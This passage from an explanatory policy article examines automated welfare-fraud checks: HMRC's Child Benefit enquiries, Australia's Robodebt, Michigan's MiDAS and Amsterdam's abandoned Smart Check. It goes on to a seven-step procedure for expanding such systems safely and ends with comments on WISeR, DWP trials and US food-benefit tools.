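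These are gross savings, and HMRC has not yet worked out what the repairs cost. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. Marks wrote in September that the five-year savings would fall below the official estimate of £350 million, but gave no new figure.

By April 2026, HMRC had paid compensation to 51 people, fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families whose payments it had suspended. The compensation totalled £3,200, an average of £63 each. HMRC regards the small total and the low number of complaints as reassuring. But only people who could show a financial loss or distress received compensation, and parents who had just spent weeks collecting bank statements may not have wanted to fill in another form.

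### The second rollout

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked every case, and staff telephoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters.

The employment check again comes at the start of the process. Claimants now have a month to send evidence before HMRC suspends anything, and another month after a suspension before it decides. They need two kinds of evidence, bank statements and travel records, instead of the previous four. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who left through the Republic and drops cases where the child was born after the trip.

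By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably before most of the results were in. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. These figures aren't comparable, because the new process removes people with jobs before it opens an enquiry. Without those people, the first rollout's rate was also about half. The new process clearly treats claimants better, but these figures don't yet show that it picks the right people more often.

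HMRC is now considering a longer look-back period to recover some of the lost savings. Marks promises safeguards, for example against opening an enquiry about an absence before the claim began. A longer period was one of the changes that caused problems in 2025, so HMRC should test it on a few cases first.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

In Australia and Michigan, officials used automated checks to accuse people of owing money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, in full operation from 2016 to 2019, was meant to find people who had earned more than they told the benefits office. The office had annual income figures from the tax authority, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme estimated fortnightly income by dividing the annual figure by 26.

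Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefit for the other half and correctly reported no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed.

Before Robodebt, officials usually investigated such a discrepancy, for example by asking the employer for records. Under the scheme, the person had to explain it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and if they didn't, the office used the average. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against around 433,000 people.

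The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. Tribunal members later set aside debts for the same reason. The department did not challenge their rulings in the tribunal's upper division, where they would have become public, and it kept pursuing everyone else's debts. By treating each lost appeal as an individual case, the department kept the scheme going for years.

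The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later returned about A$750 million. It paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two disagreed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. If a claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and some learned of this only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

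The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. When the agency extended its review to all 40,195 such findings, it reversed 85%. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. None of these figures is an error rate for all unemployment claims, and a person cleared of fraud might still have been overpaid by mistake. But the figures are much better evidence than the 90% figure for nH Predict, because the agency also reviewed cases that nobody had appealed.

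The lower error rate for findings with staff involvement suggests that people caught some of the mistakes, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### How Amsterdam stopped in time

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications for investigation, never reached full use. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers did, without treating some groups worse than others. An early version wrongly flagged applicants of foreign nationality more often than Dutch applicants. After the developers changed the weight of cases in the training data, most of the difference disappeared in tests on old cases.

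In the 2023 pilot, the city ran the model on new applications and compared the model's errors for different groups with those from the tests. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city also compared the model's selections with the caseworkers' usual screening. The model flagged more people and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

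Amsterdam ended the project because it had looked at whom the errors affected. The city had spent years on the project and could have adjusted the weights again and continued. Some applicants had already faced needless investigations, but the number was small because the city had found the problems in a pilot. HMRC's pilot had good results on the chosen measures, but nobody asked what share of eligible claimants in each region lost their payments.

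### A procedure for expanding a system

1. **Approve the whole process.** Write down how the system selects cases, the period the data cover, each check, who performs it, the letters and deadlines, and what happens to a person who doesn't reply. One named official should approve any change to this list. If the change removes a safeguard, run another pilot. An outside supplier of data should confirm the period and the matching rule with every delivery, since HMRC could not see the change in look-back period from the number of matches.

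2. **Limit the volume until results arrive.** The number of people exposed to an undetected mistake is roughly the weekly volume multiplied by the weeks it takes to notice. If that takes nine weeks, a limit of 50 a week exposes 450 people, while 5,000 a week exposes 45,000. Count the time from the slowest cases, because the first ones to close are unlikely to be typical.

3. **Ask for evidence before stopping a payment.** A family with two children receives £44.95 a week in Child Benefit. If half of 100 suspected families are ineligible, paying all of them for two more months costs about £19,500 in wrong payments, some of which the office can recover. Stopping all the payments immediately takes the same amount from the 50 families who are entitled to it. Suspending first may be justified against an organised fraud that is draining money quickly, but a parent who may have moved abroad is a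 different matter.

4. **Keep a record of each decision.** It should include the data that led to the flag, the version of the process, the checks that staff made, the letter they sent, the dates when payments stopped and restarted, and the reason for the outcome. HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring payments, or say how many people had received the long form. In January 2026 it could not fully separate the claimants cleared by the employment check from those who had sent evidence, according to Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question.

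5. **Check cases that nobody appealed.** Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. HMRC could trace a random 200 of the 9,300 claimants it found ineligible, perhaps through schools. If 10 turned out to be eligible, between about 250 and 830 of the 9,300 probably were. It should also break down all its results by region and type of claimant, which needs no new data.

6. **Set stop conditions in advance.** These should be numbers, such as the share of eligible people among those suspended, the rate of calls or the results for any one region. Someone outside the team that has to deliver the savings should be able to halt new cases on the same day. HMRC's records for the third week of August already contained enough calls to justify reading the files.

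7. **Look for everyone affected by a mistake.** Waiting for complaints leaves out people who gave up, moved or never knew. Repair should include refunds, the cancellation of debts and penalties, and corrections to any record passed to another office. It is slow work. The DWP wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid, in some cases because of its own flawed guidance, and now has to review 200,000 cases over about two years, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Software didn't cause that error, but the files that an office has to search after a software error can be just as numerous.

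### Three systems in use or on trial

Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, began a programme called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, such as nerve stimulators and some knee operations, meet Medicare's rules. The published design requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, which is a good safeguard if the clinician has time to read the file. But Medicare also pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. Judging WISeR would require refusal rates for each company and treatment, patients' waiting times, and an independent review of refusals that nobody appealed. Total savings would not be enough, because they would include money saved by wrongly refusing operations.

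In Britain, the DWP is testing machine learning to select existing Universal Credit claims for review. The trial needs a random control group, like the one for advances. Stopping claimants' payments during a review can do more harm than the choice of model. The public has little information about such systems. The government had published 125 records of its algorithms by March 2026, only 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee has separately asked the DWP to report each year on how often it uses its new powers to obtain information from banks, and what effect they have.

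American states that use AI to check food benefits have a financial reason to be strict. Under a 2025 federal law, from the 2028 financial year most states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of the benefits. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments. A separate measure covers families wrongly refused or removed from the programme, and it doesn't affect what the state pays. A tool could therefore wrongly end hundreds of claims without changing the error rate. A state should publish the number of wrongful refusals and terminations alongside its payment errors, and suspend the tool if that number rises.
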